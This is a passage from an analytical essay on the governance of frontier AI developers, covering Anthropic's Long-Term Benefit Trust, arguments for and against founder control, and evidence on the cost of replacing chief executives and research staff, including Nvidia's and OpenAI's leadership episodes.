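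As loops reads the charter, by September 2026 stockholders could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. The kill switch that Anthropic had described must therefore have been in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published. The charter's protection of the trust would matter little if stockholders could dissolve the trust another way.

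The public offering changed who could threaten the trust. In Mowshowitz's earlier reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. The employees' part of that power comes from Class E shares, which he says they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The prospectus limits Class E to certain matters, and Popular AI's description of these as "specified protections" fits his reading. Stokel-Walker adds that changing the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties. The most likely interpretation is that the founders cannot end the trust's powers alone but could do so with enough support from employees.

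Giving the most votes to employees who have pledged to give away the most stock is a sensible safeguard against greed, but a weaker one against loyalty to management. In a dispute between the trust and Dario Amodei, employees would be choosing between five trustees whom few of them had met and the people who had hired them. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in 2023 and sided with their chief executive.

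This also changes Fried and Reiter's argument. Founder LLC now has a majority of the general vote, so outside investors cannot assemble a supermajority of that vote without its support. If the power to end the trust depends on founders and staff, the trustees have less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the managers they are meant to supervise. Such a trust is unlikely to ruin the company by intervening too much, but it is also less likely to dismiss a founder.

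### When the founders' share lapses

The founders may not keep this power for life. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the share begins to lapse when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes the share back without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the share. Mowshowitz writes that the employees' Class E shares expire at the same time as the founders' share.

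The trust would then keep its right to elect most of the board, while Class A shareholders chose the remaining directors. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the directors would also be split into three groups with overlapping three-year terms. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell counted this kind of staggered board as a sign of entrenchment, though here it would help protect both managers and a body responsible for the company's mission.

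The trust will thus probably be strongest after most of the founders have left. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If he is right, the trust will have to share power with the founders during the years when its decisions matter most.

### Whether an untested power counts for much

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the offering, objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust has since gained a majority of the board's seats on paper, but it is not known to have used them in a fight with management.

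The absence of public conflict between managers and a trust is hard to interpret, because managers will avoid proposals that a strong trust would reject and have no reason to fight a trust they can ignore. Suppose a strong trust has a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first three years without a public conflict, and a weak one has a 95 per cent chance. Someone who began with even odds that the trust was strong should, after three years without one, lower that probability only to about 49 per cent.

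Smaller tests would be more informative than waiting for a crisis. The trust could publish the reasons for its appointments, disclose when its directors opposed management, or show that those directors obtained information managers wanted to withhold. It could also choose a director whom the founders publicly opposed. Frazier calls the structure a gamble on the trustees' character and notes that Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, so evidence of disagreement would be especially useful.

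Weiss doubts that even well-chosen outsiders with formal control will protect the public. They may be worse than the founders at recognising a danger, and they depend on people who control the company's money and computing power. A director who cares only about the public may give in to those people if she thinks the company would otherwise fail and leave the public worse off.

He also argues that unusual structures may put off investors and skilled employees, which would make them impractical for most start-ups. Anthropic is a strong counterexample, since it has raised enormous sums with its trust in place. But investors may have accepted the trust because they thought it would seldom interfere with them, in which case Anthropic's fundraising is not evidence that the trust is strong.

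### Who would run the company afterwards

A trust that elects directors still needs someone to replace the chief executive. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a former chief executive as its chair, but Anthropic's trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, none of which trains a person to run a frontier developer.

The directors they have chosen are better prepared. Besides Hastings, these directors include Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Any of them could probably keep Anthropic's offices open, pay its bills and reassure its customers for a few months, but none could take over directing its research.

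The obvious candidates to replace Amodei are other founders. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer, Sam McCandlish the chief architect and Tom Brown the chief compute officer. The Straits Times reports that the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and some have known each other for more than a decade. If they stood by Amodei, the trust's four directors could dismiss him but would struggle to replace him from within the company.

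If several founders lost confidence in Amodei, the trust would be much stronger. It could offer one of them his job, and four of them could use Founder LLC's vote to elect three more directors who supported the change. Employees would then be choosing between leaders they already knew, which would reduce the chance of a mass departure, the decisive threat at OpenAI.

The trustees could prepare for this without planning to dismiss anyone. They could meet regularly with each founder and the senior researchers, have their directors keep a current list of people able to serve as interim chief executive, and ask the main suppliers what they would do if the leadership changed. Many ordinary boards plan for a chief executive's sudden death, and most of those preparations would also be useful after a dismissal.

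## The view that founder control protects the mission

If the founders care more about safety than anyone who might replace them, being hard to dismiss helps them protect the company's mission, because investors can't threaten to remove them for delaying a model or turning down a profitable product. It also makes it harder for trustees to remove a founder who they think has gone wrong.

### Plans that outsiders cannot yet value

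Henry Ford lost two car companies before he succeeded with a third. Investors controlled the first. They wanted to start selling cars immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and eventually they closed the firm. At the second company, investors replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac. Ford insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company.

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) use Ford's story to explain why founders value control. They think many founders want it to pursue an idiosyncratic vision, rather than to divert money from other shareholders, as economists had usually assumed. An idiosyncratic vision is a strategy that a founder sincerely believes will earn more than the market return but whose value the founder can't prove to outsiders. Explaining the strategy fully might reveal it to competitors, or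 the strategy might rest on experience and intuition. If early results are poor, investors can't tell whether the plan is bad, the founder is lazy or the company has been unlucky.

Suppose a project needs another $10 billion and will pay $40 billion if it works. The founder thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, so she expects a gain of $6 billion. Investors think the chance is 20 per cent, so they expect to lose $2 billion and want to stop. Both sides are honest, and an audit would not settle the disagreement, so whoever has control decides.

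The founder may still be wrong. Goshen and Hamdani point out that Cadillac also did well under Leland. They use Ford to show why founders want control, not that founders are always right.

Mark Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality is a more recent example. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter urged Meta to limit this spending to $5 billion a year. Meta cut thousands of jobs soon afterwards but kept up the spending, and by the end of 2025 the division responsible had lost more than $70 billion. If outside investors had held most of the votes, they would probably have stopped him by then, and nobody would learn whether the plan could have worked.

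Founders have found it easier to get this kind of control since Google went public in 2004. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) credits that offering with showing that investors would accept a founder who kept control with much less than half the economic stake.

### Owners also make mistakes

Agency theory focuses on the losses that arise when managers make decisions. In *Principal Costs*, Goshen and Squire (2017) add the losses that arise when owners make them, which they call principal costs. Owners may misjudge the business or use their power to benefit themselves at the expense of other owners. The table applies their distinction to an AI developer, with invented examples.

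| Who has control | An honest mistake | A conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | They cut safety research because they can't judge its value | One of them pushes for a contract that helps another company it owns |
| Founders | They release a dangerous model because they trust a faulty test | They stay in charge because they enjoy the fame and power |

Giving a founder control instead of investors reduces the costs of investors' mistakes and conflicts of interest but raises the costs of the founder's. Suppose investors would cost a company $9 billion if they had control and the founder would cost it $5 billion. Founder control is better by $4 billion. At another company with the same investor costs but a founder who would cost it $12 billion, investor control is better by $3 billion. Goshen and Squire therefore want the law to let each company choose its own arrangement.

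Investors' conflicts of interest sometimes concern how much risk to take. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) notes that hedge fund managers earn much of their pay as a share of their funds' returns, which encourages them to press companies to take large gambles. It describes a similar danger with founders, who may pursue an expensive vision because it increases their personal impact.

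The theory is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened under an arrangement that a company didn't choose. A founder can always claim that investors would have done worse. The same reasoning applies to trustees, who can misunderstand a technology as easily as investors can. A company that gives control to a trust accepts the trustees' mistakes in exchange for fewer mistakes by its founders.

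### When the vision is a public purpose

In Goshen and Hamdani's theory, investors who give up control share in the profit if the founder is right. Anthropic's founders offer investors a different bargain. According to The Straits Times, the company's prospectus warns that its structure could produce decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". A strategy that loses money even if it succeeds does not meet Goshen and Hamdani's definition. They also exclude benefits that only the founder enjoys, such as pride, fame and political power. Protecting the public from dangerous AI is neither a profit shared with investors nor a private benefit to the founder, because most of the people who gain own no shares in the company.

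The case for founder control has to rest on the public's interest. Investors gain from an early release and bear only a small part of the harm if the model is dangerous, so someone has to be able to refuse them. Anthropic's prospectus describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says the company chose not to develop image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

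That decision is modest evidence for the founders' claim. Anthropic gave up a possible source of revenue, but a company short of chips might drop image generation to concentrate on something more profitable, such as writing software. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, is somewhat better evidence, since the company already had a product that customers wanted. But it may also have had a financial reason to limit the release, because a serious attack by someone using the model could have cost it a lot of money.

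Public investors have less reason to complain about founder control, because they could read the terms before they bought shares. If they expected the founders to sacrifice profit, they could pay less for the shares, as Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts. People who never bought shares but might be harmed by the technology had no chance to accept or refuse those terms.

Investors are not always less responsible than founders. Zuckerberg also claimed a public purpose when Facebook, now Meta, first sold shares to the public in 2012, writing in the prospectus that he had built the company "to accomplish a social mission". Shareholder activists later spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over the issue, The Straits Times reports. Some shareholders had been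 asking for more caution, but Zuckerberg held most of the votes and could ignore them.

### Why the case for founder control may weaken with age

The New York Stock Exchange banned shares with unequal voting rights for about 60 years, until the mid-1980s. People have argued about them ever since, mostly over whether a company should be able to have them when it goes public. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that even a structure that works well at the start will probably become harmful later.

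Their main example is Sumner Redstone, who used shares with extra votes to keep control of the media company Viacom from 1990. Investors had good reason to want him in charge then. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90 per cent of the company's equity but had no say over who controlled it. The founders of Snap, which makes Snapchat, were 26 and 28 when it went public, so they could keep control for half a century.

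Bebchuk and Kastiel give two reasons why the costs of founder control grow. A founder may age or the business may change, so that she is no longer the best person to run it. She may also sell shares while keeping her votes, which leaves her bearing less of the cost of her mistakes. The benefits shrink at the same time, because protecting a founder from impatient investors is useful only while her judgement is better than theirs.

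She also has little incentive to give up control once it becomes harmful. Suppose ending her special votes would raise the company's value by G, she owns a fraction α of the shares, and control is worth B to her personally. She gains financially only if αG is more than B. If G is $10 billion and she owns 20 per cent of the shares, she will give up control if B is under $2 billion, but if she owns 4 per cent, B has to be under $400 million.

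Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their personal equity to charity. The pledge is a safeguard because it reduces their reason to chase profit, but it also reduces what they would gain by giving up control if they became bad at running the company. The pledge has less effect if they care about how much money the charities receive.

Several studies have found the pattern that Bebchuk and Kastiel predicted. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that American companies with unequal voting shares were valued more highly than similar companies without them when they went public, but that the advantage disappeared within about a decade. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that young companies with unequal votes were at least as efficient as others, while older ones had lower margins and labor productivity and innovated less. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner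 at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, that seven or more years after going public, companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a discount to those whose special votes had an expiry date.

These comparisons don't prove that unequal votes caused the decline, because founders who agree to an expiry date may differ from those who refuse one. The studies also measure value to shareholders, so they can't distinguish a founder who wastes money from one who gives up profit to protect the public.

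Bebchuk and Kastiel would let special votes expire after ten or 15 years unless shareholders unconnected to the founder agreed to extend them. That may be too slow for an AI developer. A ten-year limit starting with Anthropic's public offering would last until 2036, and its founders expect AI to transform the world well before then. Someone who shares that expectation could accept everything Bebchuk and Kastiel say about old companies and still want founders in control now. But their argument depends on how much the business changes, not on how many years pass, and frontier AI changes much faster than television did.

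Henry Ford's career supports both sides of the debate over founder control. Control let him build the company his own way, but it also let him keep running it into old age. He handed it over to his grandson in 1945, when he was 82 and the company was losing money heavily, reportedly after his son's widow threatened to sell her shares.

### Seven founders or one

Helen Toner made a different objection on the podcast *Decoder* in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), when the host asked her whether Altman was trustworthy, she answered that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures and more people involved, with a wider range of views. Asked whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again, she said that of course she would.

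Toner was not discussing Anthropic's founders, but her objection applies with different force to different companies.

| Company | Who directs the controlling votes | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, besides the founders' ordinary shares |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 61% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Musk | About 82% after the public offering |

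The figure for Meta comes from its 2025 proxy statement, and the figure for SpaceX is a projection in its amended prospectus. Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes with only about 13 or 14 per cent of the company because he owns most of its ten-vote shares. Other shareholders at either company can outvote the founder only if he chooses not to use his votes. At Anthropic, at least four founders have to agree, and the trust still elects most of the directors.

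Sharing control among founders makes the company less dependent on one person's character. Suppose each founder has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning the mission. If one founder has control, that is also the chance that the mission is lost. If seven founders share control and change their minds independently, the chance that a majority abandons the mission is only 3.3 per cent.

Anthropic's founders are unlikely to be independent, however. They worked together at OpenAI, two of them are siblings, and they all own large stakes in the same company. Suppose each still has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning the mission, but half of that risk comes from a pressure that would make all seven abandon it at once. The chance that a majority abandons it then rises to about 10 per cent. That is still lower than the 20 per cent risk with a single founder, but the benefit is much smaller than it would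 be if the seven were independent.

The rules of the founders' company could also weaken dissent. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose her place in it if she quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for cause. If two founders resigned in protest at the company's direction, they could lose their part in the vote, which would make it easier for the other five to continue in that direction. Hirschman described declining schools losing their best critics in the same way.

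### Who could tell if the founders changed

The disagreement over founder control depends largely on whether founders' aims stay the same as they become richer and more powerful. Permanent control protects the mission from everyone else if those aims are stable, but if the founders' aims change, it protects their new aims instead.

Founders could also do harm without changing their aims. A founder who succeeds for years against sceptics' advice may conclude that sceptics are usually wrong, and start to treat her own power as part of the mission. Zarkesh described similar reasoning among Anthropic's staff, and founders have more reason than staff do to find it convincing.

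Dario Amodei has objected to so few people having so much power. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his view that the heads of big technology companies should make fewer of the decisions about AI's future and that governments should regulate it more heavily. Asked in the same interview who had elected him, he replied, "No one." His position is compatible with the voting structure Anthropic adopted a year later, since a person can want governments to decide and still prefer founders to investors until they do. The same position would also suit a founder who simply liked being in charge.

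Outsiders have struggled before to judge a controlling founder's motives. In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of the Ford Motor Company, stopped paying special dividends, saying he wanted to employ more people and sell cars more cheaply. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10 per cent, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million, reasoning that a business exists mainly for its shareholders' profit. But the Dodges had started a rival car company and were using their dividends to fund it, and historians still disagree about whether Ford mainly wanted to help workers and customers or to deprive a competitor of money.

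A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom than that court gave Ford, so his stated reasons would carry more weight today, but the corporate form doesn't help anyone find out whether such reasons are sincere. Paul Christiano argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is sensible, but some of the most important behaviour is hard to see from outside, such as a warning that managers ignored or a test they decided not to run. The trustees and directors could see more of it if they knew what to ask for.

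Founders could make such a judgement easier by agreeing to it in advance. An AI developer could adopt Bebchuk and Kastiel's expiry date but shorten it considerably, perhaps to three years, and have people chosen for their concern with the mission vote on renewal instead of shareholders who want profit. These voters would need access to the company's safety records. A founder who expects to deserve control in three years would give up little by agreeing, although she might reasonably worry that the voters would change before she did.

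## What it costs to replace a chief executive or a research team

A threat to leave a company works only if people believe the company would do much worse afterwards. The theories of entrenchment and staff power both assume the damage would be real. Directors might overestimate it, because they know too little about the company to judge or because they dread the fight. If so, a board could keep its authority by learning more. If the damage is real, the board has to make the company less dependent on particular people before it can safely dismiss any of them.

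Boards usually dismiss executives when something has already gone wrong, so comparing companies before and after a dismissal does not reliably separate the effect of the departure from the effect of the earlier trouble. Economists have therefore studied departures that nobody chose, mainly deaths and illnesses.

### Share prices after a sudden death

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) identifies 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 152 were sudden, for example in car accidents or plane crashes. For the sudden deaths, the paper measures how much more or less each company's share price moved than expected over four days around the announcement.

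| Group | Average change in share price |
|---|---|
| All sudden deaths | −1.0% |
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Companies listed within the last six years | −4.0% |
| Companies listed for longer | +0.7% |

The overall average price change is too close to zero to distinguish from chance, but the price fell by at least 13 per cent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 per cent in another tenth. Investors thought some of the companies had lost an exceptional manager and expected others to do better under a successor.

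Under the dismissal rule, a board weighs what it would gain from a successor against the cost of disruption and the risk of a mass departure. A sudden death removes the chief executive without a walkout, so the resulting change in share price roughly estimates the gain from a successor minus the cost of disruption. In the rule's starting case, that difference was 8 on a company worth 100. A rise of 8 per cent after a sudden death would be well above average, so a board in that position has an unusually good reason to want a successor.

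Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both founders in their early forties, and Anthropic has only just gone public. Jenter and his colleagues linked all these characteristics to falls in the share price, and large company size to the opposite. But such characteristics explained only a small part of the variation, so they would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of either man's departure.

Investors' beliefs were fairly accurate. Over the three years after a chief executive's sudden death, companies in the third with the worst share price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies with no such death. Companies in the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Average profitability hardly changed because improvements and declines cancelled out. This probably explains why an earlier study of 109 deaths (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found no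 unusual changes in performance.

Most earlier studies covered fewer deaths of chief executives and often included those of other senior executives. In *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (1985), Johnson and colleagues examined 53 deaths, including 33 of chief executives, and linked the changes in stock price to whether the executive had founded the company. Prices tended to rise after founders died, as one would expect if some founders had stayed too long.

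Salas (2010), in *Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths*, looked for entrenchment directly by examining how share prices reacted to 195 sudden deaths of chief executives, presidents and chairmen. Prices fell by 0.64 per cent on average, according to Financial History (2020). But they rose by 6.8 per cent when the executive had been in the job for more than ten years and the shares had recently done badly. In those cases, investors apparently welcomed a change that the directors had been unwilling or unable to make.

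The fall in a company's share price when an executive dies can understate his contribution, because the company also stops paying him. Nguyen and Nielsen, in *What death can tell* (2014), used 149 sudden deaths to compare executives' pay with their value to shareholders. They estimated that a chief executive keeps about 65 per cent of the extra value that comes from his working at that company. At that rate, if he adds $1 billion more than a replacement would, shareholders would lose about $350 million when he dies. Jenter and his colleagues found that changes in pay explained little of the price reactions in their sample, so adjusting for pay may matter less at large companies.

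Investors also seem to think that chief executives matter more than they used to. Craig Crossland of the University of Notre Dame and his colleagues studied 240 sudden deaths of chief executives and found that share prices reacted much more strongly in 1990–2009 than in 1950–69, according to Carrier Management's *How have shareholders’ perceptions of significance of chief executive officers changed* (2016). This could mean that chief executives had become more important or that investors had become more impressed by them.

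### Hospital stays and founders' deaths

A chief executive's illness shows how a firm performs when he is temporarily absent and nobody replaces him. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) combined hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced the firm's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 per cent of its usual level. Investment also fell, and the firm became more likely to get into financial trouble.

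Poor company performance might make executives ill, so Bennedsen and his colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors do not attribute to stress, and got similar results. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large as for chief executives. In an earlier paper with the same title, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that firms' performance declined after chief executives died but not after board members did.

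The effects of a manager's hospital stay were larger in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated workers, and frontier AI fits both descriptions. They were also large in firms without boards, where power was presumably concentrated in one person. But most Danish firms are small, and during a hospital stay the firm is waiting for the same manager to return. A board that already had a good successor could expect less damage.

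Start-ups suffer much more from losing a founder. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide (2022) studied nearly 1,500 deaths among people who owned at least a tenth of a new company when it began. The deaths came from tax records covering 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Compared with similar firms whose founders lived, the larger start-ups lost about 60 per cent of their sales on average. Across all start-ups, the chance of surviving two years after the death was about 20 percentage points lower.

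Any change of leader could be disruptive, but the deaths of managers who had founded their firms did more damage than the deaths of other managers. Becker and Hvide conclude that the founders themselves were special. Early employees may be special too. Kim and colleagues (2019) studied premature deaths in founding teams, which they defined to include everyone hired in a start-up's first year. Losing one member had a large and lasting effect on the firm's size, productivity and chances of survival.

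Sutskever's and Murati's new companies resemble the Norwegian start-ups more than OpenAI or Anthropic do. The founder of a firm with 20 employees may be the only person who knows the customers, whereas a company with thousands of employees has had years to spread that knowledge. The Norwegian results are therefore better evidence about OpenAI's first few years than about OpenAI now.

### Losing leading scientists

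An AI developer's board may worry less about losing the chief executive than about losing the researchers who would leave with him. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied a comparable loss by tracking the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover.

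Scientists who lost a brilliant collaborator kept more than 90 per cent of their output. The decline depended more on whether the two had worked on similar ideas than on whether they had worked in the same building. This suggests that the survivors lost a source of ideas, which a company can't replace simply by filling the vacancy.

In a later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the fields of 452 such scientists after their deaths. Collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published more, often with different ideas, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. An eminent researcher can therefore be valuable to her colleagues and still discourage other people from trying something new.

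Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016). The Nazi government drove many scientists out of German and Austrian universities in the 1930s, and Allied bombing later destroyed some university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. The same percentage loss of facilities reduced output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Equipment matters much more to an AI developer than to a university department, but these results are a reason to take a mass departure seriously even if the company keeps all its computers.

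Private companies also did worse after the Nazi government forced out their Jewish managers. In a 2021 study cited by Jenter and his colleagues, Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger found that the firms' share prices, dividends and returns all fell. This is one of the few cases in which researchers could measure the effect of many senior people leaving at about the same time.

### Why a dismissal is not like a death

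Research on chief executives' deaths leaves out the risk that employees will leave en masse when directors dismiss a chief executive, which was probably the directors' main problem at OpenAI in 2023. After a death, employees have no reason to be angry with the directors and nobody to follow to another company, so the chance of a mass departure in the dismissal rule is close to zero.

A dismissed executive can also take his contacts and closest colleagues to a competitor, as Maurice Saatchi did when British Airways followed him to his new agency. When a few companies are competing to build the most capable model, a good research leader who leaves one for another may both weaken his old employer and strengthen its rival.

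A dismissed chief executive might also come back. When a chief executive dies, employees and investors have to get used to the successor, but they can keep asking for a dismissed one while he is available. An interim chief executive will find it hard to make long-term plans with suppliers who think her predecessor may return.

In other respects, a well-prepared dismissal may harm a company less than the average death of a chief executive, provided the staff accept it. Directors can choose the timing, prepare a successor and pay the outgoing executive to help with the handover. They are also more likely to dismiss a bad chief executive than a good one, whereas accidental deaths don't depend on performance.

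### How often boards dismiss and what they think it costs

In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor tried to infer the cost of dismissing a chief executive from how rarely boards do it. He noted that large American companies dismissed only about 2 per cent of their chief executives a year. He then built a model in which directors revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability from each year's profits, and dismiss him once a successor looks good enough to justify the cost.

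Taylor's model produces the low dismissal rate seen in practice only if directors behave as though replacing a chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He estimated that most of this reflected the directors' own reluctance rather than a real cost to shareholders. That reluctance might come from friendship, the effort of finding someone new or the chief executive's influence over them. Without it, the model predicts that shareholders' wealth would be about 3 per cent higher.

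Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen think boards are less timid than the 2 per cent figure suggests. Companies often let an unwanted chief executive announce a retirement, so a count of official dismissals misses many forced departures. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), they estimated that between 38 and 55 per cent of departures would not have happened if the company had been doing well. If ten chief executives in a hundred left in a year, poor performance would explain about four or five of those departures.

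If Jenter and Lewellen are right, Taylor's $200 million estimate is too high, because a higher rate of dismissal implies a smaller cost. Their results also suggest that boards prefer to remove people quietly. Quiet removal may make a mass departure less likely, because employees have no announced dismissal to protest against. OpenAI's directors did not think they could remove Altman quietly, because Sutskever expected him to find a way to keep his job if he learned of their discussions.

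Taylor's work is the best evidence that boards exaggerate the cost of dismissing a chief executive, but it comes from companies where staff almost never threaten to leave together. Directors of an AI developer might share the ordinary reluctance he describes and also face a real risk that staff will leave together.

### Jensen Huang's 11 days away from Nvidia

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier AI models, lost its chief executive for 11 days in November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), the directors met on 11 November to consider removing Huang, who had co-founded the company in 1993. Nvidia announced his resignation the next day, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

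Huang had little formal protection. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* points out that he owned about 3.5 per cent of the company and had no super-voting shares, so the board could remove him at any time. In practice he was hard to replace. He had 60 direct reports, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026), and Morningstar analyst Brian Colello saw little sign of succession planning. With so many people reporting to Huang, few of his deputies had probably run much of the company.

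CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value* reports that Nvidia's shares had already dropped 9.6 per cent on the Monday and Tuesday. On the Thursday morning, after the announcement, they traded about 8 per cent below the previous day's close, while shares in two rival chip makers, AMD and Broadcom, rose. By early afternoon, Nvidia's shares were down 5 per cent.

The fall on the Thursday probably understates what investors thought Huang was worth, because many already expected him to go. If they had put the chance of his leaving at 60 per cent, a fall of 8 per cent would reflect only the remaining 40 per cent, and the full effect of his departure would be about 20 per cent. Dan Ives, an analyst who admired Huang, valued the shares at $300 with him and $225 without him, a difference of 25 per cent. But the scandal also made an investigation and tighter export controls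 more likely, so not all of the week's losses came from the prospect of losing Huang.

On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, above the nearly $109 billion that analysts had expected, according to CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang*. The shares rose by almost 4 per cent in late trading. The results are weak evidence that Nvidia could manage without Huang, because the quarter had ended before he left. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, told The Korea Times that the company's technical plans were largely settled for several years, and that the risk was in coordinating a very complicated business.

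Employees also campaigned for Huang's return. By 16 November, the organisers of an open letter claimed that 8,583 current staff had signed it, more than a fifth of the workforce, according to Financial Express' *'Bring Jensen back'*. The count is uncertain because signatories reported their own jobs. They asked for Huang to be reinstated while an independent investigation established the facts. On 17 November, Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

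Six days later, on 23 November, Nvidia announced that Huang was again president, chief executive and a director. Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the board said information from the US government had left it confident he posed no risk to national security. The shares rose sharply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026).

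The market's reaction is good evidence that investors thought Huang was very valuable, but it doesn't show what replacing him would have cost. Nobody had time to find out whether Kress or an outsider could do the job. The directors may have changed their minds because the security concern had gone, because the pressure was too great, or both. Nvidia also differs from OpenAI in 2023 because its customers were buying chips it had already designed, and they had few good alternatives.

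### OpenAI after its researchers left

OpenAI has lost research leaders without a sudden crisis, and those departures help to show how replaceable the leaders were. By August 2024, only three of its 11 founders still worked there: Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Several of the others, including Musk, had left years before the dismissal. Andrej Karpathy, Sutskever and John Schulman left in 2024. That September, Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice-president for research, announced their departures on the same day.

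The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and o1 a score of 142.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The three models were released 21 months apart, which makes the two increases easy to compare.

| Period | OpenAI's leading model at the end | Gain on Epoch's index | Gain per year |
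|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to December 2024 | o1 | 16.5 | 9.4 |
| December 2024 to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 24.7 | 14.1 |

OpenAI therefore improved faster after most of these departures than before them. But progress sped up across the industry, and OpenAI was spending far more on computing, which could have hidden the effect of losing people. The comparison is strong evidence only against the idea that the company could not go on without those who left.

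The departures may have hurt OpenAI more by helping its competitors. Schulman first went to Anthropic, as Leike had, and Murati's new company hired several of their former colleagues. By late September 2026, the rating service Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 above GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has thousands of other employees, so nobody can say how much of its success came from OpenAI's former staff. Some departures were also temporary, since Zoph and two colleagues returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

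The people who left OpenAI went over many months, which gave the company time to promote others. Jakub Pachocki, who knew the work well, became chief scientist when Sutskever left. If 700 people had gone to Microsoft in a single week, most of the possible replacements would have been among them. OpenAI's later success therefore suggests that the directors could have survived losing a few famous researchers in November 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could have survived the mass resignation that employees threatened.

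Epoch's index also measures only what models can do. A developer could lose its best safety researchers and still improve its score, perhaps even faster if nobody else was urging caution. The loss would matter to a board responsible for the developer's mission, but no published measure would show it.

### Whether automation makes staff easier to lose

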